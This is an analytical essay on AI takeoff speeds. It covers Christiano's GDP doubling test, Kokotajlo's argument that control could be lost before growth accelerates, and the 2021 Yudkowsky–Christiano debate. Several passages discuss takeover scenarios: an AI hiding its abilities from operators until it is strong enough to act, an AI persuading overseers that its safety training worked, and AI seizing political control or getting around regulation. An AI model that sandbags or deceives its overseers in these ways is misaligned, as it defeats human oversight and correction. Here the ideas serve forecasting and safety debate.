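People can use Christiano's four-year test to check his forecast against output statistics. To pass, world output must complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He expected the same pattern over other periods, such as an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise any takeoff would meet the condition, because if output doubles during 2040 without having shrunk over the previous three years, it also at least doubles between the start of 2037 and the end of 2040.

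Output doubles in eight years at 9% annual growth, and in two years at 41%. The eight-year version is therefore more useful as an early warning, since it should appear when growth is only a few times the usual rate.

### If AI simply replaces human work

A forum post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, made the objection that AI could improve steadily for years and hardly affect total output until just before it became transformative. Christiano replied in the comments with a simple model. He assumed that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that an hour of AI work can replace an hour of human work in any job. Then

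total output = human output + AI output

Suppose human output stays at 100 while AI output triples every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. Over the previous four years it rises from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling, so this takeoff fails the test. But human output normally grows too, and if it grows by 3% a year, total output rises about 2.2-fold over those four years and the takeoff counts as slow.

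It would not feel slow, because output, including human growth, would grow by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in the four years before the doubling year. Governments could mistake 6% growth for an unusually good year. They would almost certainly notice 11%, but by the end of that year annual doubling would be only two years away. AI output would have been tripling every year, but three years before it matched human output it would still have been less than 4% as large.

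The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows, and Christiano put the dividing line at roughly a factor of three each year. If AI output quadruples each year and human output grows by 3%, total output rises by only about two-thirds in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so takeoff is fast.

The eight-year version of the test is harder to pass. If AI output triples each year and human output grows by 3%, total output rises by only about 44% in the eight years before its first two-year doubling begins. This takeoff therefore passes the four-year version but fails the eight-year one. To pass both, AI output would have to grow by less than about 90% a year. So a forecaster who expects Christiano's four-year doubling should not assume that an eight-year doubling will give an earlier warning.

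Christiano became less confident in his forecast. In the same comment, he recalled giving a fast takeoff a 30% chance when he wrote the essay, and raised that to 40–50%. Most of the increase was for worlds close to the boundary, like the one in the table. He put the chance of a really abrupt jump below 10%, depending on the definition.

He also thought a takeoff could look fast by one measure of output and slow by another, depending on how much value one puts on AI research. Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress could speed up once AI matched the labour of millions of people, long before it matched the labour of billions. That would make a fast takeoff more likely.

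Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AGI would bring in before it transformed the economy. He guessed that the revenue was in the billions of dollars a year and growing perhaps two- to fourfold annually. If it reached tens of trillions before the transformation, he thought a slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff was slow would depend strongly on how investors valued AGI companies. At threefold annual growth, yearly revenue of $5 billion would take nine years to reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy. Four years earlier, it would be only a little over $1 trillion.

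### If AI and people need each other

AI and human work are complements if each makes the other more productive. An architect with good design software may produce more than the architect and the software could separately. Christiano thought that even modest complementarity would slow takeoff significantly, because AI would raise output while it was still too weak to replace people.

Hanson's formula for combining two sectors, (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), shows how large the effect can be. Here x is human work and y is AI work. The table above is the case a = 1, and with a = 0.5 the two are complements. If human work stays at 100 and AI rises from 1.2 to 300 as in the table, total output grows by 15%, 25%, 40%, 61% and 87% in successive years. Output roughly quadruples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so takeoff easily passes the four-year test. People would also get a longer warning,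 since growth would already be 15% when AI amounted to less than 4% of human work.

One source of complementarity is the length of tasks. If AI is good at jobs that take an hour and poor at projects that take a year, people can plan the projects and give AI the pieces. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff unambiguously slow. He also expected equipment shortages to slow progress. Doubling the researchers does not double the research, because they also need computers for their experiments and some of them duplicate each other's work.

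A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* thought complementarity would be low enough to ignore, and cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If an AI finishes its share of a job in a minute and then waits a week for a person to approve it, the company has a strong reason to remove the person. The commenter said a different view of complementarity would make a slow takeoff seem likely.

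Strong complementarity creates a different problem for Christiano. If AI makes office work almost free but factories, power stations and construction crews limit what the economy can produce, output may not double quickly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, representing half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. Spread over ten years, that adds less than two percentage points to annual growth, so AGI would have arrived in an economy still growing at a fairly ordinary rate. Christiano's forecast is therefore most plausible if people and AI need each other to some extent, but not so much that human work or physical equipment holds back output.

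### How often technologies have jumped

The claim that crowded fields leave no easy large gains is partly historical. AI Impacts looked for exceptions in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which examined 38 trends across 21 case studies of technologies that might have progressed abruptly. It called a jump substantial if it was worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, large if it was worth at least a hundred, and robust if it clearly departed from the past trend.

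They found substantial jumps in 20 of the 38 trends, and large ones in 15. In total, 63 separate events caused 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Only ten of these events caused a jump that was both large and robust. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, an update on the project, counts another five that caused robust jumps worth between ten and a hundred years of progress. For the other 48 events, the earlier trend was too unclear for the departure from it to seem remarkable.

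The speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic shows how large a jump can be. Ships had improved so slowly that, by AI Impacts' measure, the first telegraph cable in 1858 equaled 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. A second cable in 1866 added the equivalent of another 1,335 years.

The researchers deliberately looked for likely cases, so their finding that about half of the technologies jumped isn't an estimate for technologies in general. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concluded that jumps of more than about ten years' worth of progress seem rare on natural measures that people want to improve. This supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother where people are trying to make it. AI Impacts was also unconvinced by the arguments that AGI would be an exception, but considered the question open.

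These counts cover technical measures, which can be a poor guide to economic effects. The 1858 cable was a jump worth two thousand years of progress, but it failed within weeks and did little for trade until engineers laid a cable that lasted. Conversely, AI output in the table above triples every year without a single jump, yet the economy still has only two or three years of obvious warning. So even if AI Impacts is right that AGI is unlikely to bring a jump, large economic change might not come long before AGI.

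### Whether output has ever skipped the slower doubling

In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Kokotajlo looked for past exceptions to Christiano's test, relying mostly on a series of output estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong. He found two, both from before 3000 BC.

In the later one, output doubled in 1,000 years, after a doubling that had taken 6,000. For the 6,000-year doubling, Kokotajlo had to estimate how long the doubling before it would have taken. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and doubling required $1.8 billion, so at that pace a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, well above the 24,000 that the test allows. A third case nearly failed the test. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200.

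The details of the study deserve caution. In May 2020 Kokotajlo added a note that the spreadsheet behind it was temporarily wrong, and the note was still there after an update that September. The estimates for the earliest periods are also so far apart in time that changes between them could have been much sharper or more gradual than they appear.

Taken at face value, the study shows that a fast takeoff would have precedents, and Christiano himself has compared one to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times. But the exceptions are fairly narrow. In one, the earlier doubling took six times as long as the later one, and in the other about seven and a half times as long. If world output kept growing at 3% a year until the year in which it doubled, the earlier doubling would have taken about 23 times as long. No change in the record was that abrupt, although Yudkowsky expects output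 to stay on trend until the world ends.

History can't show that AI will follow the same pattern, because there have been only a few changes on this scale, and none involved a technology that could take over the research needed to improve it. The early exceptions don't test Christiano's argument about investment either, because nobody in 4000 BC was investing in farming in the expectation that it would transform the world, so nobody funded a slightly worse version first.

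## Why GDP could miss the change: the objections of 2020

A few months after checking Christiano's four-year test against history, Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that GDP was the wrong thing to measure. People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe need to know how long they have until the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how the AI transition turns out. Kokotajlo expected people to lose this influence gradually rather than on a single day. The point of no return could also come well before any visible disaster, for instance when a company deploys a dangerous system or even when it finishes training one.

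His main claim was that the point of no return could come years before or after growth accelerates. In 2020 he thought it "reasonably likely" to come first, and in a later review of his essay he wrote that it probably would. By acceleration he meant growth noticeably above the usual rate, say 9% a year or more.

Kokotajlo reasoned that AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but perhaps through different capabilities and after different delays. Suppose AI that could transform industry arrives in 2030, and companies need six years to build the factories and robots to use it. AI that could take control of a government arrives in 2033 and needs one year to do so. The point of no return then falls in 2034, two years before growth picks up, even though the AI that causes it arrives three years after the industrial AI. He thought that anyone who expected the two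 events to coincide had to explain why both the capabilities and the delays should match.

### How people could lose control in an ordinary economy

The simplest way GDP could miss the change is through a sudden takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky described, in which all the important skills improve together, too quickly to affect growth first. Kokotajlo also described several ways that don't require a sudden takeoff.

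An AI might win a political or military struggle before it could transform the economy. The necessary skills might be easier to develop, and cost would matter less. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction could afford one as an adviser. Politics and war can also move faster than industry. Many companies need more than two years to build a factory, which is longer than Hernán Cortés took to conquer Mexico.

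An AI whose safety training had failed might not have to conquer anything if it could persuade the people in charge that the training had worked and that its critics were paranoid. In 2020, Kokotajlo described those critics as a tiny group who wrote blog posts. Such persuasion looks harder now that legislators and the heads of AI companies argue about superintelligence in public, but an AI could still mislead the few people who decide whether to deploy it.

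People could also cause the loss of control. A company that dismissed the risks might use its AI to win the argument over safety, or AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on a response. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, so that technology capable of raising output never reached the market. Somebody might use AI to cause a catastrophe, which could be easier than speeding up the world economy. Research tools might improve so quickly that dangerous systems arrived while companies were still installing earlier ones that were profitable but not dangerous. Kokotajlo later added Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation could hold back AI's economic effects until AI was powerful enough to get around it.

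These routes make a good case that the two events could happen at different times, but they are weaker evidence about which is likelier to come first, because Kokotajlo didn't make a similar list of ways growth could accelerate while people were still firmly in control. Christiano remained unconvinced after the two discussed the essay. Kokotajlo recalled that Christiano expected AI products to take far less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy each system and speed up the economy before a much better one existed.

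### Would an observer in 1700 have seen it coming?

Kokotajlo's historical precedent was European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Nobody in 1000 AD could have said whether Western or Eastern powers would come to dominate the world, but by 1700, Kokotajlo argued, the answer was fairly clear, and people elsewhere could do little to change it.

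A commenter objected that European growth was already extraordinary by then. He used population as a stand-in for output, as Hanson had for foraging societies:

| Period | Britain, growth per year | Spain, growth per year | World, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% annual growth is fast if it lasts, because it doubles a population in 500 years. Over the 6,000 years before 1000 AD, that rate would have produced roughly a 4,000-fold increase, while the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold.

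Kokotajlo replied with a series for world output in which growth reached 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700. Growth had been slightly higher in the half-century before 1350, but he attributed that to recovery from earlier disasters. On these figures, an observer could first have suspected a new growth mode around 1700, after most of the conquests Kokotajlo had in mind.

The commenter translated this into modern terms, with US output doubling in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubling again in seven. Kokotajlo's observer would be confident that something had changed only at the end of the second doubling, though life would have become clearly strange before that. The commenter said this wouldn't surprise him, and wondered whether he and Kokotajlo disagreed about much. Kokotajlo still thought a sharper separation plausible, but conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported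 it less than he had believed.

The Spanish figures support Kokotajlo's argument more than either of them mentioned. Spain conquered much of the Americas in the sixteenth century, yet its population grew hardly any faster between 1500 and 1700 than before, so its growth gave little sign of its new power. Britain's growth would have given a sign if anyone had been compiling the figures, but it would have taken generations to recognize. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times. At those speeds, two centuries would pass in two to twenty years.

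### What Kokotajlo would track instead

Kokotajlo proposed judging a takeoff by conditions in the "crucial period" leading up to the first potential point of no return. The more of these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff:

- AI systems have failed in smaller ways that people could learn from.
- The important AI systems differ from one another, so they are less likely to share the same flaw.
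- Many more people are seriously worried about AI risk.
- Several projects are near the frontier of AI progress.
- The world has already become strange, with important events happening quickly.

To show that output could be a poor guide to these conditions, he described two scenarios. In one, weaker AI is so profitable that everyone is alarmed about AI years in advance, but new technology spreads so slowly that growth later jumps from 3% to 300%. This takeoff fails Christiano's test despite the long warning. In the other, a government takes over the country's large computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform industry quickly, so growth rises gradually and the takeoff passes the test, although people have already lost control.

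Kokotajlo's conditions are closer to what people want from a slow takeoff, but much harder to measure. Christiano's test can be applied using only output figures, whereas two observers could disagree about whether the world had become strange enough to meet Kokotajlo's conditions. In the comments, he agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries would be a better indicator than world output, and that the share prices of AI companies would be significantly better than GDP.

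### When half the basket becomes nearly free

Output figures could also mislead because of how statisticians combine different goods. Suppose people spend $50 on things AI can make and $50 on things it can't, such as land. AI then makes the first group much cheaper, while the price of the second stays the same. How much real output rises depends on what people do with the savings.

| Fall in price of the AI-made half | Output if people buy both halves in fixed proportions | Output if people keep spending half their money on each |
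|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times as high | 3.2 times as high |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 times as high | 100 times as high |

In the middle column, a basket that used to cost $100 costs $55 after the tenfold fall and just over $50 after the 10,000-fold fall. The further thousandfold improvement adds only 10% to output. A commenter on Christiano's definition raised this problem because the technology in the two cases would be very different, and the world might be too. The right-hand column shows that the problem disappears if people want enough of what has become cheap. Economists' models of bottlenecks in automation depend on a similar question.

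Even in a simple economy, measured growth depends on which prices are used. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, imagined an economy that produces three units each of apples and brass, all at $1 a unit. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and production rises to 15 units. At the old prices, output has tripled, from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has risen by only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. US statisticians now use a chained index, which averages the two methods and links each year's growth to the next. This index would show output roughly doubling. But once people spend little on brass, further increases in brass production add little to measured growth.

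Wentworth concluded that smooth GDP growth is almost no evidence of whether technology advances smoothly. One reader objected that cheap goods should count for less, since the transistors of 1960 helped to plan moon missions and many of today's are used to watch short videos. That is a reasonable defence of GDP as a measure of what people gain from one more unit of a good, but not as a measure of how powerful the technology has become.

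New products can also lower measured growth while making people better off. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy in which food production grows by 5% a year until somebody invents the string quartet, whose supply grows by 1% a year. If people come to spend 80% of their money on quartets, measured growth falls to 1.8% a year, even though everyone has as much food as before and now has music too. Trammell accepts that richer countries and later decades usually are more prosperous, but argues that GDP is a poor way to compare possible futures, and that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse.

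Spending on AI is already growing much more slowly than AI output. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by over 2,000% a year. The newsletter Import AI quotes an estimate that the AI sector's output was worth about $250 billion in 2025, and an explanation that revenue grows only moderately because prices fall almost as fast as output rises. However, the 2,000% figure describes how much AI work the sector can supply, and customers have not necessarily benefited twentyfold.

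There is a limit to how much growth GDP statistics could be missing today. In a discussion of *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, one participant had the loose impression that people would not pay enough for free services such as email to change GDP growth very much. The participant also noted that growth figures for the 1700s and 1800s have similar gaps. Problems with measuring prices are therefore a weak reason to think that AI has already transformed the economy, though they would matter more after AI had made a large share of today's goods nearly free.

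### The productivity J-curve

A company that adopts a major new technology often has to retrain staff and redesign its work before it benefits. Statisticians count the wages it pays for this, but mostly don't count the new methods as output. So measured productivity can dip and later rise steeply, in a J-shaped curve.

Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop making the product and reorganise the company around AI. The ten then return to production, and the 100 workers make 120 units a year.

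| Year | Measured output | Output including the reorganisation work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 |

The statistics show a 10% fall followed by a 33% jump, when the real gain was 20%. If many companies reorganised at the same time, GDP could look weakest while they were preparing for the largest change.

In the comments on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett cited the growth economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that inventions such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer can lower output at first because they require costly restructuring. AI could shorten this stage by doing much of the reorganisation itself, which would fit Christiano's expectation of quick deployment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes productivity gains missing from standard accounts among its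 proposed indicators, but notes that regularly updated estimates are hard to find.

### What GDP is still good for

Christiano chose output partly because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. Output pays for weapons and soldiers, and a country's factories can usually switch to making weapons. Scholars who study past wars sometimes multiply GDP by GDP per person to predict who wins, because a poor country must spend most of its output on keeping people alive. If two countries each produce $1 trillion a year but one has 100 million people and the other has a billion, the smaller country scores ten times higher.

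Output can also show when one country is outgrowing the rest of the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that a country would need to start with more than half of world output to do this, and finds it plausible that the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested treating economic power as an upper bound on when the point of no return comes, because an AI that controlled over half of world output could probably win by force. A government could use GDP to judge a rival state's strength, but it gives little warning of an AI that gains control by deceiving or advising people.

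### Short timelines and the four-year test

In later comments, Kokotajlo argued that Christiano's test would probably fail if AGI came soon. He wrote that if AGI arrived in 2030, Christiano's view implied that output would double between 2025 and 2028 and again during 2029, and that growth should already be accelerating, but he saw no sign of this. Kokotajlo took the lack of acceleration mainly as evidence against a slow takeoff, whereas Christiano, by his account, took it mainly as evidence against AGI within ten years. He also recalled Christiano saying that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

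Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, repeated the argument after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. He thought superintelligence was only a few years away and would double economic output within a year or less. In his view, that left little time for weaker AI to spread widely enough to double the economy first.

Each year of ordinary growth makes the test harder to pass. If growth is only 3% a year for the first two years of a four-year doubling, it must average 37% a year for the remaining two. After three such years, output would have to grow by 83% in the fourth. Christiano's slow takeoff is still possible if AGI arrives in 2045. But if superintelligence arrives within three years and a one-year doubling follows immediately, a slow takeoff would require growth to jump almost at once.

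## The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano on investment and regulation

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* section by section in a chat channel. Christiano joined him that evening, and the two argued until after midnight. Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra continued the argument the following week. Cotra, who had written a long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, spent much of the time trying to work out what the other two disagreed about.

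She thought they were closer on the technology than they sounded. Christiano expected the step from subhuman to superhuman AI to take about two years, while Yudkowsky thought it could take anything from two hours to two years. They disagreed much more about the period before that. Christiano expected AI to be earning trillions of dollars by then. Yudkowsky's main forecast was that world output would keep growing at about 5% a year, his rough figure for the existing rate, until AI suddenly killed everyone. Kokotajlo had argued that people might lose control before growth picked up, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would pick up at all while people were alive.

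### Does most of the technology bring most of the impact?

Christiano's argument depends on every powerful AI having a slightly weaker predecessor that affects the world almost as much. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a predecessor but not that it would have much effect. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so but was useless as a source of power, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes before the Flyer weren't slower aeroplanes. He also noted that a year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions.

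Yudkowsky distinguished between how much of the technology a system contains, how capable it is, and how much it changes the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added only a few ideas to existing AI, yet it played far better than earlier programs. So a small technical advance can bring a large gain in capability.

A small gain in capability can also bring a large change in impact. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It does nothing suspicious because it expects them to catch it, whereas an AI that can hide everything has no such reason to wait. Astral Codex Ten gives a numerical example. If an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon, it should pretend to be weaker for a year. During that year it would affect the economy less than its real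 abilities allowed.

Christiano answered with a calculation about Go. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Some of the gain came from running it on more hardware, and his final estimate was about ten years, which would just about count as a substantial jump by AI Impacts' standard. Christiano explained the jump by saying that hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind, AlphaGo's developer, put a large team on it.

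Yudkowsky objected that people can always find a measure afterwards that makes a surprise look predictable. He didn't remember AI researchers announcing a year in advance that they were about to beat the best Go players. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed. Christiano pointed out that his own graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before the match.

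Christiano replied that the Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that by then an industry of many companies was improving aircraft. He thought inventions usually start small in this way, and nuclear weapons were the most extreme exception he could accept. Even in that case, a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions built the bomb, in a project that cost tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more to make bombs significantly more destructive per dollar than conventional weapons.

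The historical cases favour Christiano on how quickly a new technology affects the economy. But it took people years of work to turn the Wright Flyer into a useful aeroplane. If an AI can do the equivalent work on itself, it could go from impressive to economically important much faster.

### Chimpanzees and the years in between

Christiano had already answered the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit would have had a sales department all along, so its sales would have grown more steadily.

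Yudkowsky granted that this would change the path of AI to some extent, but thought developers might still find a change like the one that produced humans before weaker AI had spread through the economy. For Christiano's scenario to happen instead, he said, somebody would have to build an AI that is general enough to transform the economy but not general enough to improve itself. Businesses would have to adopt it within about a year, despite regulation. Then nobody could build anything much better during the four years in which output doubles. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect all of this.

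The argument then turned to brain size. If humans are mostly chimpanzees with bigger brains, intelligence improves fairly predictably with scale, and companies can see what their money will buy. Yudkowsky said that would be "a pretty different world". He noted that elephants' brains weigh three to four times as much as ours, and that large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than our ancestors could. Since neither became as intelligent as humans, he concluded that our ancestors must have had better algorithms, which made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

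Christiano replied that chimpanzees are exceptionally clever, and that brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds. This suggests that the important changes came well before humans split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky said his view didn't require a major new algorithm after that split, though he expected many smaller ones. That weakens the chimpanzee comparison as evidence for one late, decisive insight, but it doesn't show that AI will spend years in a profitable middle stage. If AI history ran in proportion to evolutionary history, the seven million years between the chimpanzee stage and modern humans would correspond to about one year of AI research, though Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison very forced.

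Christiano's stronger argument was that a slow self-improving AI would come before a fast one. If people double AI's abilities every year, AI working alone should become the main source of progress once it can also double them in about a year. By the time an AI could do so in ten seconds, a slower version would already have taken over. He also thought that the time an AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence might halve each year. At that rate, an AI that needed two years would arrive 13 years before one that needed two hours, and it would reach superintelligence long before the faster one arrived.

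This argument depends on the time falling smoothly. Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to a short period, as in his comparison with a reactor, because an AI below the threshold would never get there however long it ran. But even Christiano's smooth version does not guarantee much economic change. In the simplest case he considered, once AI takes over, the next doubling takes six months, the one after three months, and so on, for a total of one year. He described a case in which earlier AI had done almost nothing for the physical economy when that year began, which he considered coherent but extreme and unlikely.

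### Regulation as the limit on growth

Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend because he thought permission rather than technology limited it. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day but may need years to get approval to sell it. Perfect machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. A self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is worth very little on existing roads. It could be very valuable in a new, fenced-off city with no other cars, but he didn't expect anyone to build one.

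On this view, AI produces large economic growth only once it is capable enough to get around the rules. Yudkowsky compared e-gold, an early digital currency that the authorities had shut down, with Bitcoin, which had stayed beyond their control. A 10% better e-gold would have been just as illegal. But an AI that could get around governments in general would probably already be dangerous, so AI would cross the dangerous threshold before the growth happened.

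Christiano replied that he expected early growth to come from factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment, power lines and the many other things that go into data centres, rather than from houses and hospitals. He thought some governments might refuse to let companies build them, but that it was unlikely all would. Cotra added that Google was already using AI to share work among its chips, and that no regulator had stopped it. Much of hardware design, manufacturing and logistics is also out of public view.

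Yudkowsky doubted that countries would differ so much, since the whole developed world restricts migration in much the same way. He also thought the gains in Google's example had little room to grow, because a company can only improve how it divides work among its chips so much. He guessed, with less confidence, that even ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much.

How far Christiano's reply rescues his four-year doubling depends on how much of the economy escapes regulation. Suppose the regulated part keeps growing by 3% a year and relative prices stay the same. For total output to double in four years, the rest must grow at these rates:

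| Share of output that escapes regulation | Growth it needs per year |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 25% |
| Half | 30% |
| One-tenth | 77% |

Christiano expected hardware and software, including manufacturing and research, to reach 10–20% of output by the time AI took over its own improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that if AI sped up the whole process of making chips, this would matter more to a takeoff than he usually assumed. In his example, computing starts at 2.5% of world output and quadruples. This adds only 7.5% to output, far from a doubling, but gives AI developers four times as much computing. Regulation is therefore a good reason to expect little warning from GDP before a takeoff, but a much weaker reason to expect no boom in chips and data centres.

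Regulation could also make a takeoff more sudden. Christiano said a fast takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. By then the unused AI might be much more capable than the first systems that could have helped.

### Could an outsider find the winning idea?

Yudkowsky and Christiano differed most over investment. In 2021 Christiano thought companies were spending roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected these sums to grow into the trillions before AGI, partly because AI would be earning a lot and partly because investors would expect it to earn much more. A newcomer would then have to beat an industry that had already spent trillions looking for improvements.

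Christiano thought jumps like AlphaGo happen when a field goes from individual programmers to one large, well-funded team. He thought avoiding such jumps doesn't take trillions of dollars, because a field with hundreds of billions invested is already hard to leap ahead of. But he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending went from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

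Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view assumed an unusually efficient world. The investor Peter Thiel argues that innovation depends on "secrets", things that people could discover but few yet know, and that innovation slowed when people stopped believing in secrets. Yudkowsky said that in Christiano's world there are no secrets on the route to AGI. Everybody knows the way there and how profitable it will be, and somebody has paid for each step as soon as it became possible. Nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial idea before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky had written fiction about a world of people this sensible, but he didn't think the real world was like that.

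Yudkowsky gave several examples of breakthroughs in parts of large fields that received little investment. The Wright brothers' budget was tiny compared with what the world spent on developing vehicles, and the first nuclear reactor was a small part of military research. Companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind began AlphaGo, but he knew of no other team of about 15 people, with access to a large company's chips, building anything similar. So he could imagine a trillion dollars going into AI research while the system that ended the world came from "a weird prototype off to one side".

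Total investment therefore matters less than how developers divide it among approaches. If they split $1 trillion equally among 1,000 approaches, each would get $1 billion, and a company that put $10 billion into the right one could still leap ahead. If they put most of the trillion into a single approach that led to AGI, an outsider would have very little chance of overtaking them.

Christiano expected investment to go to the techniques that lead to AGI because he thought they would also be useful for ordinary products. He doubted that an idea could greatly improve general problem-solving without helping with anything companies were already selling. He also thought that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was already becoming predictable. He estimated that the transformer, one of deep learning's biggest advances and the design used in the GPT models, was only about a factor of three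 ahead of a carefully tuned version of the older design it replaced on language.

Yudkowsky was sceptical of that figure. He said he wouldn't have predicted how important transformers would become even if somebody had described them to him in advance. Christiano agreed that nobody could have, but thought people could still predict that some such improvements would come. If each one is worth only a threefold increase in computing, a rival can make up for missing it by buying more chips. A rival couldn't easily do that for a single idea worth a thousandfold increase, and a few modest surprises can't rule out such an idea.

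Yudkowsky also questioned whether investors act early enough. He had read about the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, several weeks before its shares and related stocks fell sharply. Financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry and are easier to enter, so if they react late, he saw no reason to expect AI investors to pay for every useful system years in advance. Christiano noted that the wider market had drifted down 2.5% over two weeks before losing another 1.5% in the latest few days, and left readers to draw their own conclusion. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the larger swings around Evergrande itself.

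Yudkowsky did not rule out Christiano's picture. He thought the first route to AGI might extend an approach that had already made people rich or, a little less plausibly, emerge during the rush to invest in one. A leader could still be well ahead in that case, as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was despite its competitors' billions. If such a leader then took off suddenly, a large change in investment would still have come first.

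Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was an awkward case for Christiano because he believed it was selling its chips for about ten times what they cost to make. Yudkowsky asked how that could last if investors rush to compete away large profits. Christiano answered that Nvidia had not sold enough chips to make its lead worth attacking, and predicted that competition would erode the markup. He admitted that he had expected Google to compete harder than it did, and that a similar bet had cost him over the previous year, when the chip companies he bought rose by 50% and Nvidia rose by 70%.

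### The predictions they put on record

Most of these statements come from quick chat messages, and several are guesses about what would happen shortly before AI transformed the world, with no date given.

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Google alone spends hundreds of billions of dollars on it | "Pretty darn prohibited", along with the rest of this boom |
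| Chips and their inputs | A massive expansion that bids up input prices "crazily" | Included in the same remark |
| Cost of the whole effort, including chips and data centres | Around $10 trillion | Over $50 billion on one project is weak evidence for Christiano, and $10 trillion is strong evidence |
| Nvidia | Its markup shrinks, and its shares do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI | No counter-prediction |
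| AI coding tools | Revenue starts below $10 million a year, then roughly doubles every year | Neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap within two would be very surprising |
| World growth of 10% in one year before catastrophe | Very likely | "Genuinely hard", but not impossible |

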